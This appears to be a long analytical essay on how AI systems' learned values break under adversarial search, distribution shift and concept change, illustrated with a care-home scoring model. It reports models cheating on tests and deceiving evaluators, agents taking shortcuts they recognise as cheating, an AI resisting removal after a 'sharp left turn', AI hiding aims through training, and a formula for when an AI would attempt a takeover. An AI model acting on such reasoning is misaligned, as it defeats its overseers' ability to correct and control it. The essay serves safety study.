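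FAR AI's team gave researchers a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance of solving it afterwards and a 35% chance of never solving it. These were subjective guesses, but hardened Go programs and image classifiers later failed, which fits the team's doubts about an early solution.

The argument is strongest when the helper stays fixed. If people notice that the main model has started to fool the helper, they can correct the helper during training, but they have to do so faster than the main model finds new tricks, and the tricks must not fool them too. The helper also doesn't have to be perfect. An optimizer gets a high score in whichever way is easier, so it will do the task honestly as long as deceiving the helper is harder. People may be able to make deception harder than honesty on simple tasks, but deception may well be easier on tasks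 they can't check.

### Values that steer a search

Alex Turner agrees that no grader will withstand a very capable search, and concludes that developers shouldn't build agents whose goal is a high grade. In a parable from 2022, a mother can give her son either the desire to work hard or the desire to do whatever she would rate as working hard. While he is young, he behaves much the same either way.

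The son who wants high ratings learns how his mother's judgment works as he becomes cleverer. She has a crush on the gym teacher, so she rates plans that involve time near the gym slightly higher than they deserve. Eventually he finds an argument so persuasive that she gives an absurdly high rating to a plan with no work in it. The son who wants to work hard has no reason to look for such an argument, since it wouldn't get any work done.

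Turner notes that robust grading seems just as hard for planting flowers or making diamonds as for human values. If so, the difficulty comes mainly from running a strong search against a grader rather than from the complexity of human values.

Turner describes values as influences on decisions rather than as a grader. A person's love of candy consists of many small tendencies that become active in particular situations, such as reaching for candy when hungry. The person would still love candy without a few of them. These tendencies affect which plans the person thinks of and pursues, but no part of the mind searches for the thought that would excite the person most. An agent that can predict its own thinking could foresee that an unlimited search for highly rated plans would turn up one that deceives it. If it wants diamonds, it will avoid that search, because being deceived doesn't produce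 diamonds.

Turner sketches a planner of this kind. It starts with a plan to do nothing, generates five changes at a time, and adopts one that it predicts will improve the result. Suppose the care home's planner considers five changes a week and V overrates one option in 1,000. After a year it has considered 260 options, and the chance that at least one was overrated is 23%, compared with more than 99.99% for a single search over 10,000 plans. The chance would be lower still if the options came mostly from sensible past plans.

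One critic objected that this only hides the conflict. If the AI's concept of a diamond differs from the programmer's, the AI may find a clever way to make what it calls diamonds, which will look to the programmer exactly like exploiting an error. Turner answers that the AI isn't searching for the differences between the two concepts, any more than two people with different tastes in coffee are searching for the differences between their tastes.

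That answer is right about the agent's motive, but it doesn't help the resident. A planner that learned from the records to sincerely value calm residents can reflect on its values indefinitely and find nothing wrong with the sedative. Turner's design keeps an agent from fooling itself about what it values, but people are still at risk if the agent learned to value the wrong thing.

Turner's argument also covers only how a trained agent makes decisions. Developers may still train the agent with a reward model, and then the curves that Gao and colleagues found apply to that stage. The agents that recognized a shortcut as cheating and took it anyway behaved more like the son who wants high ratings, so developers can't assume that training by reward will produce an agent like the other son.

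### Searching less hard

Developers can also limit the search itself, for example with a quantilizer, which picks a plan at random from the best-scoring share q of a base set of plans. Even if that share contains every overrated plan, the chance of picking one is at most 1/q times the chance when picking from the whole set. If one plan in 1,000 is overrated, the risk is at most 1% when the quantilizer picks from the top tenth and at most 10% when it picks from the top hundredth.

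In the earlier model, a plan drawn from the top tenth has an average true worth of 1.2 if V's errors are normal and about 0.7 if they are heavy-tailed. The full search over 10,000 plans gave 2.7 and 0.03, respectively. The quantilizer gives up more than half of the gain with normal errors but keeps a useful gain with heavy-tailed ones, so a developer who doesn't know which kind of error V makes has good reason to use it.

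Turner doubts it works for ambitious goals, because the guarantee depends on the quality of the base set. Hardly any of all possible action sequences produce many diamonds, and some of the high-scoring ones may involve building another dangerous AI. A base set of plans that people have used is safer, but it contains no new plans.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a theoretical case for limits. They study agents with a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, and compare two ways an agent can be badly informed. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot pursuing a randomly chosen objective may rearrange the world into something unrecognizable. They call an agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the performance levels of these two robots.

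Under the theorem's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting its capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable outcomes. The theorem applies to an agent that knows its environment and exactly maximizes an objective that nobody corrects along the way. Real systems differ from this agent in several respects, so the theorem is better evidence of where the danger lies than of how close it is.

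Some people think limits give up too much. The critic in the faces dispute argued that most very good futures would look strange to us today, so a system that stays close to the familiar can't reach them. Competition may also push developers to relax the limits. Grace expects some pressure the other way, because customers who can't specify a goal exactly have reason to avoid a system that pursues it relentlessly, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. But some of the harm would fall on other people, so Grace thinks customers would probably still choose systems that pursue goals harder than is best for society.

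A limit also has to be in the right place. When Gao and colleagues penalized their language model for moving away from its original answers, the effect on the gold score was the same as stopping the training early, though they caution that this may depend on the settings. The penalty changed where on the curve the system stopped but didn't improve the curve. The proxy score can't show where the peak is, because it keeps rising after the true score starts to fall. In the care home, V would score each week higher than the last, and the manager would have to send nurses to check on the residents to learn when the improvement had ended.

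## Which kinds robustness research tests and repairs

Before relying on V, the care home could try to find out how it fails. Researchers have built many tests and repairs for learned models, and most target adversarial or distributional brittleness.

| Family of work | Adversarial | Distributional | Ontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Reduces it within the permitted set | Sometimes helps, sometimes harms | No |
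| Certified bounds | Prove a limit within the permitted set | Only for changes that stay in the set, such as slight noise | No |
| Benchmarks of natural shift | No | Measure it for the shifts they include | No |
| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Weak, since a search can find errors that look familiar | Flags new inputs, misses old inputs with new meanings | Can reveal a split if it reads the new variables |
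| Reward-model benchmarks | Little, unless they include the winners of a search | Measure it if the answers are of a new kind | No |
| Consistency tests | Little | Measure it for small changes such as rewording | Slightly, through questions with impossible premises |
| Audits of conduct | Measure it if auditors search for failures | Measure it in staged situations | Only by accident |

### What the families cover

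Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better search may find errors that the training missed. A certified bound is a proof that no change in the permitted set can alter a model's answer for a given input. For the score built from 1,000 features with weights of 0.01, an adversary who can move each feature by at most 0.02 can move the score by at most 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.2, so a resident who scores 0.75 stays above 0.5. For a deep network, the exact maximum is usually too hard to compute, so the proof uses a cautious upper limit instead. The proof shows only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified too, such as a score of 0.97 from V for a resident with bedsores.

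Benchmarks of natural shift use human-labeled inputs from a new source, so they cover only the shifts that somebody thought to collect. Some repairs for distributional brittleness don't need data from the new situation. In Liu and colleagues' method, Just Train Twice, engineers train a simple model, give extra weight to the examples it gets wrong, and train a second model on the reweighted set. In V's 5,000 records, the walking cue fails on 100 and the sounder judgment on 200, with about 4 failures in common. If each of the walking cue's failures counts λ times, the walking cue makes 100λ weighted mistakes and the sounder judgment makes 4λ + 196. The sounder judgment makes fewer weighted mistakes once λ exceeds about 2, so V could be ready for the hip ward before the ward opened. This assumes that those 100 records are real exceptions. If the nurses mislabeled them, the second model will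 learn the nurses' mistakes.

The home could also try to detect cases that V can't judge reliably. *Machine Learning Safety* (Hendrycks, 2022) distinguishes robustness, which is withstanding change, from anomaly detection, which is detecting it so that a person can check the unusual cases. A simple detector flags inputs where the model has low confidence in its own answer. This worked better than modeling how common each input is. Engineers can improve the detector by collecting odd examples and training the model to have low confidence on them. For example, a classifier of cats and dogs trained this way on rhinos and telephones will also be less confident about airplanes.

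Such a detector could easily fail in the hip ward. A healing patient's record looks much like that of a sick resident, so V would misjudge it with high confidence. If the detector reads only the comfort value that an engineer computes as 1 − d, the sedated woman has an unremarkable 0.9. If it reads pain signals and distress separately, her record stands out, because the two were equal in all the old records. A detector can't determine what comfort should now mean, but it could flag cases where the home should ask.

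A reward-model benchmark gives a scorer pairs of answers that people have judged and counts how often the better one gets the higher score. This count can be badly misleading about how well the scorer guides a search. In the earlier model of care plans, a scorer with normally distributed errors ranks a random pair of plans correctly 75% of the time. A scorer with heavy-tailed errors ranks about 80% of pairs correctly, because three quarters of its errors lie between 1 and 2, and errors of similar size mostly cancel in a comparison. The second scorer would therefore do better on the benchmark, although a search over 10,000 plans finds a far better plan with the first. To detect this difference, the benchmark would have to include plans that scored highest in a large search.

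Auditors put a model in staged situations and examine what it does. They can reveal adversarial brittleness by repeatedly changing a scenario until the model misbehaves. Training can make one test uninformative while a broader audit still finds the problem. This happened when Anthropic trained Claude on cases resembling its blackmail tests.

### Does resistance to attack carry over to ordinary change?

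If defending a model against deliberate searches for inputs that make it fail also prepared it for new situations, one repair would address both adversarial and distributional brittleness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020), the largest early test of this idea, compared 204 models trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection.

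A fair comparison has to allow for the fact that better models do better everywhere. Suppose that one model falls from 80% on the usual test to 75% on new photographs, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second loses more but is still ahead. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β, which gives the accuracy on the new photographs that one would expect from an ordinary model with a given accuracy on the usual test. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this expectation,

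ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are its accuracies on the old and new photographs. They also measured relative robustness, the change in acc₂ when engineers add a defense to a particular model. A useful defense should raise both.

On ImageNetV2, a set of photographs that other researchers had gathered to reproduce the original test, resistance to adversarial attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness (−0.05). Resistance to artificial corruptions such as blur and fog was only weakly correlated with it (0.24). Only training on larger and more varied datasets helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. At best, it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 percentage points, and one model trained on 300 times the usual data gained nothing.

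There were exceptions. On tests of classifying neighboring video frames consistently, adversarially trained models beat expectations by an average of 6.7 points on one dataset and 4.9 on another. But adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much that, for one common design, they still did worse than undefended networks. On paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects, one adversarially trained model beat expectations by 22.7 points and also beat its undefended counterpart by 5.7 points.

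The video result fits the theory. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains that any change that causes an error must be at least as large as the distance from the input to the nearest error, so increasing that distance provably increases robustness to random noise. Neighboring video frames often differ by small changes to many pixels. A photograph of a chair from a new angle may differ greatly from the original in its pixels, even though a person sees the same chair, and then the guarantee doesn't help.

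A model's defense against attack can survive a distribution shift. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) trained defended models on several kinds of images and tested them on a kind they had not seen. The models' measured resistance to attack and their certified bounds both carried over, though visual similarity between the old and new images poorly predicted how well they did. So a V hardened against reworded notes might still resist rewording in the hip ward, but it could be wrong about the patients there.

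Adversarial training can make a model more dependent on cues that later fail. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) showed this for linear models in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*. For example, suppose V can use a sound feature that equals a resident's wellbeing and a spurious one that, in the training records, copies it with a little noise. Ordinary training gives the sound feature a weight of 1 and the spurious one a weight of 0. An adversary who can move the pair of features by a Euclidean distance of r can then shift the score by up to r × √(1² + 0²) = r. With weights of ½ and ½, the largest shift is r × √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71r. Adversarial training therefore moves weight onto the spurious feature, which makes V's scores less accurate when that feature stops tracking wellbeing.

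The result depends on which changes the adversary is allowed to make. If it can instead move each feature separately by up to r, it can cause a shift of r under either choice of weights. The spurious feature then gains an advantage only if it varies on a larger scale than the sound one. Moayeri and colleagues found the same condition.

For language models the evidence is thinner and surveys disagree. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) treats resistance to attack and performance on unfamiliar data as separate and potentially conflicting, while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) presents adversarial training as a way to improve performance on unfamiliar data. Yang, Tab and colleagues made an early direct comparison in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) and found no consistent relationship across three models.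 One of their defenses had the model inspect and clean up its input. With Llama-2-13B, it lowered accuracy on one set of attacked inputs from 77.4% to 58.3% and raised accuracy on unfamiliar product reviews from 75.7% to 80.5%. With Mixtral, it improved both. The comparison used only a handful of settings per model, and Yang and colleagues call for more tests.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) give a better explanation of why transfer fails. They report that a hardened model may refuse a request disguised by an elaborate computed string, then comply when the same request is in the past tense or another language. They distinguish two sources of error. The search may miss the worst change near a training example, or the training examples may not cover the language people use. Standard methods work on the first and neglect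 the second.

Their repair uses a text generator that works backward from a harmful response to prompts likely to produce it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each kind of harmful request, kept the 16 most effective, and trained on the worst small changes to those prompts. The resulting models were substantially more robust than earlier ones. A theorem supports the method by showing that if no loss exceeds M and the generated prompts differ from real ones by an average of ε, the worst-case loss measured on generated prompts is within 2Mε of the true figure. But nobody can measure ε directly, because the true distribution of harmful prompts is unknown.

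Resistance to attack therefore seems to carry over when the new situation resembles a change permitted in training, but this doesn't help with a hip ward that nobody anticipated. Better coverage helps with both kinds of brittleness, but a person or a generator has to produce the missing cases.

### Right on average and right every time

Most benchmarks report an average, which is little help in judging how dependable a model is. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% right. When one success in repeated tries was enough, they scored 100%, so they had the ability. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated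 tries and variants, they averaged 86%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and the strict measure ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these figures aren't failure rates for easy questions in general. Taori and colleagues studied the effect of such filtering in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that one network had misclassified. Networks weaker than that one scored near chance. Among stronger ones, each extra point of ordinary accuracy came with at least eight points on the filtered set. A test built from some models' failures can therefore make later models appear to improve very quickly.

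V could average 97% in two ways. If its errors are random, each resident has an 81% chance (0.97⁷) of getting a correct score every day for a week. If V misjudges the same 3% of residents every day, two or three of the eighty never get a correct score and the rest always do. The second pattern is probably worse, because those residents could go without a needed visit indefinitely, and only a test that tracks individual residents over time would reveal it.

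Variation between identical tries is separate from the three kinds of brittleness, because the input, the mix of inputs and the terms all stay the same. A search can still exploit this variation. If a scorer wrongly approves a bad plan 3% of the time, a planner that submits the plan twenty times has a 46% chance of getting it approved at least once.

Models' stated views of the world vary in this way too. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) describes giving eight models a reworded version of an 18-item questionnaire, ten times each. The average scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those from the original wording, but developers who looked only at averages would miss that individual answers were less steady. On average, models disagreed with themselves 13% of the time and with each other 22% of the time. Self-disagreement ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

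Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered 100 grade-school math problems in seven ways and at several strengths, producing 4,473 tests. The four models tested were small or from earlier generations. Each kept at least 80% of its usual accuracy even under the heaviest paraphrasing, but conflicting instructions, such as an added command to ignore the problem, eventually pushed all four below that level.

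Some of the altered problems had no answer, and the right response was to point this out. The models did so for 92% to 95% of problems that left out essential information. When a problem had an impossible premise, three of the four models objected only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise calculated a number. The fourth, Phi4-mini, was the weakest at ordinary math but objected 47% of the time. The instructions asked for a numerical answer, which may have discouraged objections, though the models objected to missing information under the same instructions.

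This test comes closest, of those described here, to testing for ontological brittleness, because a system that always returns a number would also hide the fact that the sedated woman's comfort is undefined. But the models in Golsefid's experiment had not revised their concepts, and an impossible premise is different from a concept that has become ambiguous.

### Adversarial training for values

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* presents the success of adversarial training on images as a reason for some hope about alignment. One reply to that essay objects that the method needs a set of permitted inputs and correct labels for all of them, and that nobody can supply either for values.

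Small pixel changes rarely alter what a photograph shows, so its label usually still applies. But a planner that searches for a high V isn't restricted to small changes, and if it can reshape the world, the predicted results it scores could include almost anything. A permitted set that stays close to the old records leaves out the plans such a system would find, and widening the set to include those plans adds cases to which the old labels no longer apply.

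Like the reweighting for a flu outbreak, recent methods that prepare for a range of distributions can't help with a kind of case that is missing from the data. For example, Zhang and Birrell (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, train against the worst distribution within a certain divergence of the training data, which gives harder adversarial examples more weight.

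The home could drop the assumption about labels and ask nurses to judge whatever plans the search finds. Suppose each round of attack produces 10,000 plans and a nurse needs one minute for each. One round then takes 167 hours of work and nine rounds take 1,500 hours, and nine rounds were not enough to secure the Go program that Tseng and colleagues hardened. The labels might also be wrong where they matter most, because V learned from nurses, and a plan that exploits an error V shares with them will pass their review too.

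In the same discussion, someone pointed out that people handle unfamiliar situations by reflecting, experimenting and telling each other what they find, rather than by instinct. Labels produced this way should be more reliable than a nurse's verdict after one minute, but each one takes far more work to produce.

Hu and colleagues avoid the difficulty for one narrow value. Their training treats certain responses as harmful whatever prompt leads to them, so a change to the prompt doesn't have to preserve its meaning. They could therefore limit only the number of search steps, not the size of each change. This works because people can list responses that a model should not give. A similar list for a care home might include untreated bedsores, but most states of the home can't be listed this way. A long sleep, for example, may be good for one resident and a sign of sedation in another.

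### An experiment on a concept that splits

Liu and colleagues sort the causes of distribution shift into selection bias, spurious correlation and changes in how common each label is. None of these involves a change in the model's own concepts. The smiling-faces benchmark and AgentOnto's tests cover parts of a test for ontological brittleness, but neither changes the concepts a model used to learn a value. A more direct test would teach a model a value concept, then teach it a finer theory that splits the concept, and compare its judgments with those of people who had learned the same theory.

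The subject should be invented, because language models have already read a great deal about pain and distress. The experiment could go as follows:

1. Describe an imaginary farm animal whose keepers record a single quantity called "ease". Show people and models the same 200 cases, with the keepers' verdicts on how well each animal was doing, until both can judge new cases of that sort.
2. Teach both groups a new theory, in which ease turns out to be the combined effect of two bodily processes, a and b. The two were equal in every earlier case. The text contains no verdicts and no words of praise or blame.
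3. Check that both groups have learned the theory by having them predict how various treatments affect a and b.
4. Have both groups rank treatments that change a and b by different amounts, and allow "I can't say without knowing more" as an answer.

Each ranking limits how much weight a person or model can be giving to a consideration, as it did for pain signals in the sore hip case. Researchers should compare the spread of these weights, not just their average. If 60% of people prefer one treatment and 40% prefer another, a model that always picks the majority's choice gives a single answer to a question on which people are divided. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a 60% preference from an 80% one takes about 80 people and 80 models. The models should come from separate training runs, since asking one model 80 times would measure only that model's randomness. The order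 of the treatments should also vary, because early cases can influence how people extend a concept.

Two comparison groups would help identify the cause of any difference. Models in the first would see a and b from the beginning, always equal, and learn the same verdicts. If these models depart from people's judgments just as much, the cause is the unfamiliar combination of a and b, which is a distributional problem. Models in the second would learn a theory that explains ease by one deeper process without splitting it. Their judgments should stay the same, as judgments about fever did when physicists explained temperature. If they change, the extra training has disturbed the value concept for some other reason.

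The experiment could also test a separate scorer like V. Engineers would train the scorer on a model's internal representation of the first 200 cases, then teach the model the new theory and leave the scorer unchanged. If the scorer then misjudges the old cases, the update has broken the connection between the scorer and the model's representation. If it still gets those cases right but ranks the new treatments confidently, researchers could compare its ranking with the model's direct answer. The model might answer that the theory doesn't settle which treatment is better, even though the scorer ranks one first.

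Agreement with people would not prove that a model had extended the value correctly. People who have read one page about an imaginary animal may have no settled opinion, and a theory that splits one quantity into two is much tidier than most real revisions of a world model. The share of "I can't say" answers might be the most informative result. If half the people gave that answer and the models almost never did, this would suggest that the models were treating an open question as settled. A developer could then look for the same tendency in a system about to receive a new world model.

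## Which kind threatens learned values most

A care home with a limited budget has to decide which failure to guard against first, and writers on AI risk disagree about which. Some expect a search for high scores to do the most damage, while others worry more about revised concepts or ordinary change. Others think none of these has to be decisive as long as people can correct the errors. Few use the terms adversarial, distributional and ontological, so matching their arguments to the three kinds takes some interpretation.

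### Search finds the errors

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* contains most of the premises for the view that adversarial brittleness threatens learned values most. People who rate an AI's behavior make systematic errors, and a system that predicts their ratings perfectly has learned those errors too. A more capable system examines options that people never consider, and people can't pick out the bad ones by reading the plans because the consequences depend on facts that only the system knows. Yudkowsky compares this to showing an air conditioner's design to someone in the thirteenth century, who could study every part and still not see why cold air comes out. A wide search for high scores is also likely to find a plan that the scorer overrates. If all this is right, the danger grows with capability even when the world and the system's concepts stay the same.

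The weakest premise is that a capable system will look for whatever its value concept scores highest. Carlsmith thinks a safe AI would use a concept such as honesty mainly as a filter. An honest person rejects actions that involve lying and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. Carlsmith imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty", which agrees with honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. The most schmonest action might be bizarre, but the AI only has to classify correctly the actions it considers.

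How well this works depends on how the planner chooses among the plans the filter accepts. Suppose 1% of care plans involve deceiving a resident's family, and the filter misses one in a hundred of those. Then one plan in 10,000 is deceptive and gets accepted. A planner that picks at random from the accepted plans will almost never choose a deceptive one. But suppose the planner considers 10,000 plans and picks the cheapest one the filter accepts, and deceptive plans are always cheaper than honest ones. There is a 63% chance that at least one deceptive plan gets through the filter, and if so, the planner will choose a deceptive plan.

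Carlsmith acknowledges this problem, which the AI safety literature calls the nearest unblocked neighbor. A system barred from one route to its goal takes the closest route still open. Carlsmith also expects people to want some AI systems that pursue results over years. For those systems, filtering weakens the argument from search but does not defeat it.

### Evidence corrects beliefs but not values

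The argument for putting ontological brittleness first builds on Soares's 2022 claim that an AI's capabilities generalize further than its alignment:

1. At some point an AI becomes able to understand and act in fields far outside its training.
2. Its abilities carry over because many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately. Soares compares this to a well that systems slide into from many directions.
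3. These lessons leave open what the AI is trying to achieve, and nothing equally strong pulls its goals toward what people want.
4. The new abilities also give the AI reasons to get around limits that its developers trained into it. For example, an AI that has been shut down can't achieve its goal.
5. Its alignment therefore fails just as its capabilities leap ahead, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn".

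Soares imagines a company that trains an AI in video games and simulations. The AI pursues goals described in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment was easy. After the "sharp left turn", the AI still predicts accurately but is no longer willing to be removed.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay from Goodfire AI, explains the third step by comparing two errors that training might leave in a model. In the first, the model has learned from a quirk of the data that answers to problems with logarithms usually start with the digit 2. When it uses such an answer to simulate a bridge in a storm, the simulation goes wrong, and the model can trace the mistake. In the second, raters rewarded flattery along with kindness, so the model values seeming nice and also likes making people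 depend on it. The model may notice this desire, but no simulation fails because of it. Whether the model suppresses it depends on what else it values.

The argument so far is about generalization and could apply to ordinary distribution shift. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, connects it to ontology in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). Science advances when people generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them. An AI that could do all three by itself would keep changing its own concepts and options. Byrnes illustrates this with a demigod who designs human drives for the Africa of 100,000 years ago and then leaves. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and contraception. The drives are the same, but people have used their growing knowledge to create choices she hadn't planned for.

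In the care home, an AI that confuses pain signals with distress will learn the difference through observation, but it can't learn that way how much each should count toward comfort.

The easiest premise to dispute is that nothing pulls an AI's goals toward what people want, because people can pull them that way. Byrnes summarizes Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope's case for the opposite conclusion, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to achieve it. Byrnes, for instance, doesn't know how to make a super-plague but firmly opposes making one. An AI that has learned such preferences can apply them to things nobody yet knows how to do, and it can ask when it is unsure.

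Byrnes thinks the disagreement is largely about supervision. People can say what they want as an AI's concepts change if they follow each new idea, but not if the AI goes through many revisions alone. In mathematics, a program can check every step of a proof, so an AI can learn a lot without human judgment. Byrnes is more concerned about AIs that learn to judge their own ideas in fields such as law and moral philosophy, where no such checker exists.

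Soares's third step therefore seems too strong for a closely supervised system but plausible for one that works alone. The evidence for the whole argument is also hard to assess. Its main example is human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced a species that invented condoms. This is a single case, and it involved no foresight or supervision. Soares also says in advance that good answers to moral questions would be little evidence against the claim, and admits that skeptics may therefore stay skeptical until it is too late.

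### An agent that asks what its goals mean

In 2025 an alignment researcher made a related argument about agents built from language models. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap in ability. Suppose a helpful and honest agent is comparing products for a user. After sorting the reviews, it asks itself why it did that, and answers that the user wanted an evaluation. It may then ask why it does what users want.

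Developers train agents to ask what their subgoals mean, since misunderstanding a subgoal wastes work. No sharp line separates subgoals from the top-level goal, so an agent may ask the same question about that goal. The top-level goal exists only as tendencies in the agent's weights, so the agent has to work out what it is. It may conclude that its goal is what its developers intended. But it could also decide that being helpful means acting on whatever text came earlier in its input, with no need for a human, or that preventing harm means forcing people to be safe. If the agent has a lasting memory, one such conclusion could affect everything it does later. Once it settled on an interpretation, it would also have a reason to protect it from further change.

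One objection is that an agent gains nothing by changing its goal, since deciding to want something else won't help it fetch coffee. The researcher answers that the agent would be trying to understand its goal, which does help it succeed. This explains why an agent might start such reasoning, but not why it should end badly. A kind agent would presumably judge interpretations by kind standards, as people usually do. The researcher doubts that this is enough, because emotions and social instincts anchor human reflection, and language models lack them. The researcher also lists many more bad interpretations than good ones, but the list doesn't show how likely each one is, and the researcher admits to being unsure.

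As of September 2025 the researcher had found no experiment that tested the argument directly. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) provides some indirect evidence against it. Training models to reason about stated principles improved their alignment, even when the base model supplied the training signal, so thinking about values doesn't generally undermine them. But people chose the principles in that work, whereas the agent in the argument asks whether such principles are its goals at all.

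Much of this danger may also be distributional. When the agent imagines how its goals would apply if it ran the world, it tests them on a situation far from its training, but its concepts can stay the same. The failure is ontological only if the agent starts to divide "help" or "harm" into several things that used to go together.

### Change needs no adversary and no new concept

The simplest argument is that distributional brittleness is the greatest threat. Every deployed system meets situations that differ from its training, whether or not anyone searches for errors or revises a concept, and current models already generalize poorly in several known ways. The Goodfire essay adds that developers don't fully know what the training situations were. Labels contain mistakes, programs have bugs, and agents find strategies that nobody considered. An AI with human-like empathy might even do worse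 in training than a less empathetic one, because it would pause between calculus problems to consider whether the work was doing any good.

Distributional failures are common, but a rarer failure can do more harm if it goes unnoticed for longer. In the hip ward, V gives eight wrong scores each morning, which adds up to 24 if the nurses notice after three days, whereas one wrong score each morning adds up to 365 if nobody notices for a year.

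A better version of the argument concerns only the change that occurs when an AI gains an opportunity to do serious harm. Developers can test the AI without that opportunity, but eventually they may have to rely on it when it has one. Carlsmith describes this as generalizing from safe inputs to dangerous ones. *AGI Ruin* makes the same point about an AI that could defeat its creators, since it evaluates that option for real only once it expects to succeed. If the first such failure is irreversible, developers can't collect examples and retrain the AI.

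Carlsmith accepts that this could be hard but doubts that the change has to be large. Developers could make an AI more capable while it is still confined, test it thoroughly at that level, and only then give it more access. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a much larger change, because a superintelligence would constantly have options unlike any in its training. The argument is strong if the change is that large, but much weaker if developers can approach the dangerous situations in small steps.

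### Whether people can correct errors in time

Grace doubts that any of these failures must be decisive, because people can respond. The outcome depends on whether people can correct the effects of slightly wrong values faster than those effects build up. Companies and governments also have aims that don't match everyone's, and laws and social pressure restrain them, though imperfectly.

Shah agreed that freezing a learned measure of value and then making the agent much more capable would be reasonably likely to go badly, but added that a system that keeps learning can improve its measure of value along with its other abilities. Shah would also prefer an AI that tries to help over one that guesses people's values and maximizes them. The helpful AI would be like a personal assistant, who helps without knowing all of an employer's values.

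Recent experience offers some support. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, says that early models with heavy reinforcement learning cheated on tests, deceived evaluators and lied a lot. People noticed these faults, and Leike thinks the problem increasingly looks solvable. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by another Anthropic researcher, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but says the hard part remains. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%. His personal forecast assumes an effort that nobody has yet made.

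The correction argument assumes that people will notice an error before it does lasting damage. They may miss it, for example when an engineer defines comfort as 1 − d and every old test still passes. Someone in the debate over Grace's essay raised the worse possibility that an AI hides its aims to get through training. Training would then no longer keep those aims close to the intended ones, so they could be completely wrong rather than slightly off.

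How fast the AI's role grows also matters. Suppose nurses can review 80 of its decisions a day, which at first is all of them. If the number of decisions doubles every four months, it reaches 5,120 a day after two years, and the nurses can review only 1.6% of them. Other AI systems could check the rest, but the home would then also depend on those systems' value concepts. Grace's argument is therefore most convincing for visible errors in a system whose role grows slowly.

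### Optimization and power

How much harm an uncorrected error does also depends on how hard the system optimizes and how much power it has. An AI that wants only paperclips would create little of value even if it pursued them weakly. An AI with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness would mostly behave helpfully until a very strong search led it to cases where its idea differs from ours. Carlsmith thinks the case for fragility is weaker for rules about how to act than for long-term goals.

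Power affects both what an AI can do and what it has reason to attempt. Suppose that, by the AI's own standards, taking over the world is worth 1, failing in the attempt is worth 0, and leaving people in charge is worth B. If its chance of success is p and it has no scruples about the means, trying is the better option when

p > B.

An AI whose values differ slightly from ours might see little worth in a future that people had optimized for their own values. Let B be the value it places on leaving people in control, on a scale where successfully seizing power is worth 1 and failing is worth 0. The AI then favors an attempt only if its chance of success, p, is greater than B. An 11% chance is enough if B is 0.1, but the AI needs to be more than 99% sure if B is 0.99. People can make an attempt less attractive by restricting the AI's options, which lowers p, or by credibly promising to share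 power, which raises B. If the AI has scruples about the necessary lying and violence, and these lower the value of an attempt by c, it needs p − c > B.

If an AI is practically certain to succeed in seizing power, and can do so in a way that avoids its scruples, even a very good alternative won't deter it. Carlsmith points out that this is also true of an AI with excellent long-term values. In that case, brittle values matter mainly because they affect what the AI does with its power. Dividing power among several AIs might not help, because if none of them had the right values, each could turn its share of the future into something worthless to people.

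This reasoning applies no matter which kind of brittleness made the AI's values differ. Anyone ranking the three kinds therefore has to specify the system, including what it optimizes, how long it runs and who can stop it.

### How the ranking changes with the system

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence so far, not measurements.

| System and kind of brittleness | Likelihood | Warning before harm | Repair | Severity |
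|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frozen reward model:** adversarial | Almost certain | Only from new human judgments | New labels, which help less each round | High if the trained system is widely used |
| Distributional | High, since training changes the outputs | New human judgments | Fairly easy with labels for the new outputs | Moderate |
| Ontological | Low while its inputs stay fixed | Good, if old cases are retested | Usually easy: refit the scorer | Moderate |
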